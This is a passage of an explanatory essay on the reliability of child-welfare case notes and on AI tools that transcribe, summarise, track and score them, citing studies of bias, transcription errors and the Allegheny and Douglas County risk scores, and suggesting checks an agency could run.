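Saxena and colleagues (2022) used the Midwestern agency's notes to study the caseworkers rather than the families. They asked what work caseworkers do that nobody counts, what limits their freedom to decide, and who holds power in a case. They used a topic model to see which subjects dominated as cases went on, and compared three groups of families with different numbers of contacts with the agency.

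They found that workers did a good deal beyond their formal duties where the law leaves gaps. Earlier researchers who observed staff at the same agency had not found these patterns. One likely reason is that an observer sees only the weeks she is there, while the notes cover every week.

A slanted note can be as useful as a fair one for studying what workers write. If they write twice as much about missed appointments as about kept ones, that difference is a finding about workers. But errors matter when the researcher uses the notes to study what workers did. Workers have to show that they made "reasonable efforts" to help, so they have a reason to record every voicemail and leave out the times they forgot to call. A count of calls taken from the notes will probably make the agency look more diligent than it was.

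Saxena and colleagues report that the balance of power between staff, birth parents and foster parents varied with the type of family, which complicates the common belief that workers hold the most power. This finding also needs careful reading, because they measured power as it appears in workers' writing. A worker who feels helpless in front of a judge may write as though she had little power over the mother, and the mother might disagree. The researchers recommend combining this kind of analysis with qualitative research, which could include asking parents for their own accounts.

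### Finding and summarising information

Software can find plain facts in notes, such as a mention of heroin, nearly as reliably as a human reader. The writer may still have been wrong, but a worker who sees the original sentence, its date and its author can judge whether to trust it. For example, he can see that the mention of heroin came from a neighbour's suspicion, and phone the clinic to check. The safest search tool therefore directs him to the original note instead of replacing it.

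For a reader in a hurry, a summary replaces the original notes, and summarising can add errors of its own. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, describes research led by Sam Rickman on AI summaries of case notes. The summaries used words that suggest serious health problems, such as "disabled" and "complex", significantly more often for men. They were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe those needs as less serious.

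This is differential error, and it arises after the worker has finished writing. A council could train its staff to describe men and women in the same way and still give its managers unequal summaries. According to the article, nobody outside the councils knows which language models they use, so it is hard to say how many councils have this problem.

### Tools that record visits and draft notes

Some agencies now use software to write case notes. In one such system, Magic Notes, one model turns recorded speech into text, then a language model summarises the text for the case file, according to the system's public record, *Newcastle City Council*. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reported in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that social workers in 85 local authorities use AI transcription.

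Audio recording should remove some of the writer's errors. It would have captured nearly all of the questions and answers that the Israeli investigators' notes missed, and workers would not have to recall a visit days later. But a recording wouldn't show an empty refrigerator, and it would include only the answers to questions the worker thought to ask.

The published results are mostly about speed. In a pilot described in the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, workers spent 50 to 60 per cent less time on case notes and assessments, and the transcripts were more than 96 per cent accurate. If that means 96 words in 100 were correct, a fifty-minute conversation at 150 words a minute would contain about 300 wrong words. Most would be harmless, but "she's not using" could become "she's now using". The accuracy figure also doesn't cover errors in the summary that goes into the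 file.

CARE reports that serious errors, including false warnings of suicidal thoughts, have appeared in official records. A worker would be unlikely to invent such a warning, so the software has introduced a new kind of mistake. Speech recognition can also introduce differential error. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites medical studies in which it was less accurate for some accents, dialects and speech disorders. A mother with a strong accent could therefore get a worse record than her neighbour from the same careful worker.

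Workers are supposed to correct the draft, which reintroduces their own judgment. Coram (2025) reports that social workers using Magic Notes often reworked the text in their own style and added details. They need to add what only they saw, such as the kitchen, but they can also add loaded words, as clinicians did when they edited AI-drafted medical notes.

Other tools work from the worker's notes, without audio of the visit. Tan and colleagues built a prototype with GPT-4 that turned workers' rough notes into formal reports, and 24 practitioners tried it with details from real cases. Some said they could "copy and paste" the results, though one would first correct a client's nickname that the tool had misinterpreted. Such a tool can't restore anything the worker left out, and it could turn a hunch in the notes into a confident statement under the heading "Risks".

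Nobody yet knows whether AI transcription tools remove more error than they add. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) points out that no independent, systematic evaluation compares them on accuracy or bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker works, spoke to 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. The institute found that councils were measuring efficiency but not the effect on people in care, according to the Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes another finding, that social workers take full responsibility for the output but differ widely in how reliable they think it is.

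The public seems to care about the human check. Meers and colleagues gave 1,102 carers in England one of three stories about a social worker's assessment of a man or woman called Alex. The worker typed the notes, corrected an AI summary, or used an AI summary without checking it. The researchers subtracted the percentage who disagreed with a statement from the percentage who agreed:

| Statement | Worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
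|---|---|---|---|
| The process gave enough information for a fair decision | +39 | +43 | −14 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | +53 | +15 | −3 |
| It gave Alex enough control over the assessment and the record | +18 | +6 | −44 |

Carers trusted a checked AI summary about as much as a worker's own notes as a basis for a decision. But in the story they read, the worker had made corrections where necessary. The experiment can't show how often a real worker who is short of time would notice that something was missing.

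### Tracking a family's progress

The Canadian agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* worried that it kept some families' cases open longer than necessary. Its staff and university researchers examined 52,748 notes on 720 families, whose cases had lasted 5 to 840 days. They wanted to know whether software could identify if a family was working on its service plan.

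The researchers began with BERTopic, a topic model that turns each text into numbers representing its meaning and groups texts with similar numbers. It found 60 topics in the notes, 38 in the plans' objectives and 82 in the planned activities, practical steps such as learning to control anger. They merged these topics into broader themes, which agency staff corrected. The plans and notes shared most themes, including parenting, health, housing and custody, so the notes at least covered the right subjects.

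The researchers then gave a note and a planned activity to Llama 3.1, a small language model running on local computers. They asked it to summarise the note and say, yes or no, whether the summary indicated progress or work on the activity. To check the model, one researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | Kappa | Relevant notes the model missed | Irrelevant notes it wrongly flagged |
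|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 13.5% | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 14.6% | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 13.4% | 38.2% |

The false flags are a serious problem for an agency looking for stalled cases. Suppose a 300-day case contains forty notes in a row that have nothing to do with the plan. At the rate in the table, the model would flag about 19 of them, so the case would look active.

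Some mistakes came from the set-up. The researchers had removed people's names, so if a plan required the father to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also missed a note that a client was in hospital on a "Form 1", because it didn't connect the hospital's initials or the form with mental health care. The model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better on both.

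Better software wouldn't settle every case, though. One plan said that separated parents would work with a family mediator, but they were in conflict so often that the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself, which wasn't her job. The agency's own staff could disagree about whether this was progress on the plan. Managers might say it wasn't, but workers might count it because they often go beyond their duties to win a family's trust.

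The researchers learned something more useful by reading the notes. In the longest cases, fewer and fewer notes concerned the plan, because new problems had made it outdated. For example, a parent under house arrest can't visit a child as the plan requires. When the researchers used the model to sort notes by theme, they found that workers in these cases increasingly tried to contact people about matters outside the plan. They only spot-checked the theme labels. Still, software that detected this shift could prompt a worker to revise the plan without having to determine whether the parent had failed.

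A worker's fixed habits do less harm when notes are used to track one family over time than when an agency compares families. If she always makes the kitchen sound worse than it is, a cleaner kitchen will still read as an improvement. But if a more lenient colleague takes over, the family may suddenly seem to improve. A tracking tool should therefore show every change of worker. It also needs reasonably complete notes. If a father attends eight classes and the worker records two, the tool will count two, even if its software makes no errors.

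### Scoring families

The strongest evidence for scoring comes from Allegheny County, whose tool uses structured data. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 hotline referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20. It recommends an investigation by default for most of the highest scores, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate those referrals.

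Before screeners had the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. But the drop may reflect some other change in 2016, such as a wider effort by the county to reduce disparities.

For removals from home, the researchers could allow for this. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every referral that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the tool could influence only the other referrals, which mostly allege neglect. The abuse referrals therefore show what would have happened to the racial gap without the tool, provided that the two gaps would otherwise have moved together:

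effect of the tool = change in the gap for neglect referrals − change in the gap for abuse referrals

The published estimates imply that the gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.8 points for neglect referrals and 0.1 points for abuse referrals. The difference, 1.7 points, is about half the original 3.5-point gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to almost no change, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler comparison that used only neglect referrals over a longer period gave a similar and more precise estimate.

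The tool also seems to have helped screeners find children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted closed referrals that were followed by a foster care placement within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of referrals for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children. The paper also cites an experiment by Grimon and Mills, who gave workers elsewhere access to a risk score at random and found that access reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries. Injuries are a better outcome to measure than removals because the agency doesn't decide which children are injured.

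So a score can narrow racial gaps, and may make children safer. But the Allegheny tool didn't use caseworkers' descriptions of families, and much of its benefit came from the default rule. Among high-scoring referrals, the screening gap fell by 6.0 points from a baseline of 9.2, because the rule left less to each screener's impression. A score built from notes would reintroduce workers' impressions, and a default rule would then base decisions on them. When Field and colleagues added notes to another county's model, the racial gap in false alarms more than doubled among children who had notes.

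The Allegheny study also has weaknesses. The screening gap across all scores widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. The researchers treat removal as a sign of severe maltreatment, though they acknowledge that agencies sometimes remove children by mistake. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is much more critical. The ACLU objects that the tool predicts the agency's own removals, which the tool then influences, and criticises giving a household its highest-scoring child's score. Under a recent version of the rules, the tool would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

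The two studies are compatible because the audit examined who gets high scores, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examined how decisions changed. Suppose that, without a tool, screeners investigate 80 per cent of high-risk Black families and 65 per cent of high-risk white families, and that a default rule raises both figures to 90 per cent. Given the audit's shares of high-risk households, investigations of high-risk families would rise from about 26 to 30 per 100 Black families and from 13 to 18 per 100 white families. More families of both races would be investigated, but the gap would narrow even though the tool labelled a larger share of Black families high-risk.

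The ACLU also objects to features that a parent can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. That feature applied to 65 per cent of referred Black households and 40 per cent of others. An old note that calls a mother "hostile" could also count against her permanently. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. An agency could run the same test on notes and drop them from a score if removing them lowers the AUC as little.

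In Douglas County, Colorado, workers saw a score but had no default rule to follow. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores, and those teams discussed each report before looking up its score. They accepted scores that agreed with their own judgement, ignored those in the middle and explained away the rest. Scores changed only two decisions, and in both the team took the report more seriously.

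Workers complained that the tool relied on a family's history and didn't use the current report. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with the mother. A worker said the team would investigate whatever the score was, and guessed that without the family's record the score "would be a 1". This complaint is a good argument for including text in a score. Eiermann and colleagues end by asking how workers would respond to newer AI tools that read descriptions of such incidents.

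But the workers at the meeting had just read the report. A score based on the same text would partly repeat what they already knew. The researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision, so a team might easily mistake the repetition for a second opinion.

### Checks an agency could run

An agency can test its notes before it relies on them. Each of these checks detects some errors and misses others:

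| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers visit together and write separate notes before talking | Differences in what they notice, how they word it and what they omit | Mistakes and prejudices they share |
| Compare notes with recordings of the same visits | Missing, invented or altered statements, including the worker's questions | Anything a microphone can't pick up, and lies that the worker quoted correctly |
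| Test a model on workers whose notes it has never seen | Predictions that depend on particular writers' habits | Bias that all the writers share |
| Compare predictions with outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as treatment for injuries | A model that predicts the agency's decisions and not harm | Harm that nobody outside the agency recorded |
| Ask the family to read and correct the note | Wrong facts, missing explanations and pressure that the worker didn't record | Things the family hides or is afraid to dispute |

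The second observer shouldn't read the file before the visit, or both workers may arrive expecting the same thing. An agency that uses a transcription tool and keeps the audio already has most of what it needs to check notes against recordings. It could compare the AI draft and the worker's edited version with the same recording to find out whether the tool or the worker introduced each error.

To test a model on unseen writers, developers need to set aside all the notes by some workers. They usually set aside some families at random, which leaves notes by the same workers in both the training and test data. If one worker handles most of the court cases and always writes "mom" instead of "mother", a model may learn that "mom" predicts foster care. Testing on workers left out of training would expose this through a fall in accuracy. A fall could also mean that those workers had unusual cases,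 so developers should repeat the test with different workers left out.

Records from outside the agency also need care. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to overlook it if the child was white. The agency should therefore count broken bones, not doctors' suspicions. It also needs outcomes for families with low scores to learn which children the model missed.

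Checking for racial bias can take hundreds of visits. In the earlier hazard example, workers wrongly reported hazards in 10 per cent of one group's safe homes and 20 per cent of the other's. The agency would have to check about 200 safe homes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 30 in each, it would expect three false reports in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

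Asking the family to check the note costs much less, but a signature isn't enough, as the British witness statements showed. Someone other than the caseworker could go through the note with the mother and ask what is wrong or missing. Next to "seemed uninterested in her son", she might write that she had finished a night shift two hours earlier, and the agency could check that with her employer.
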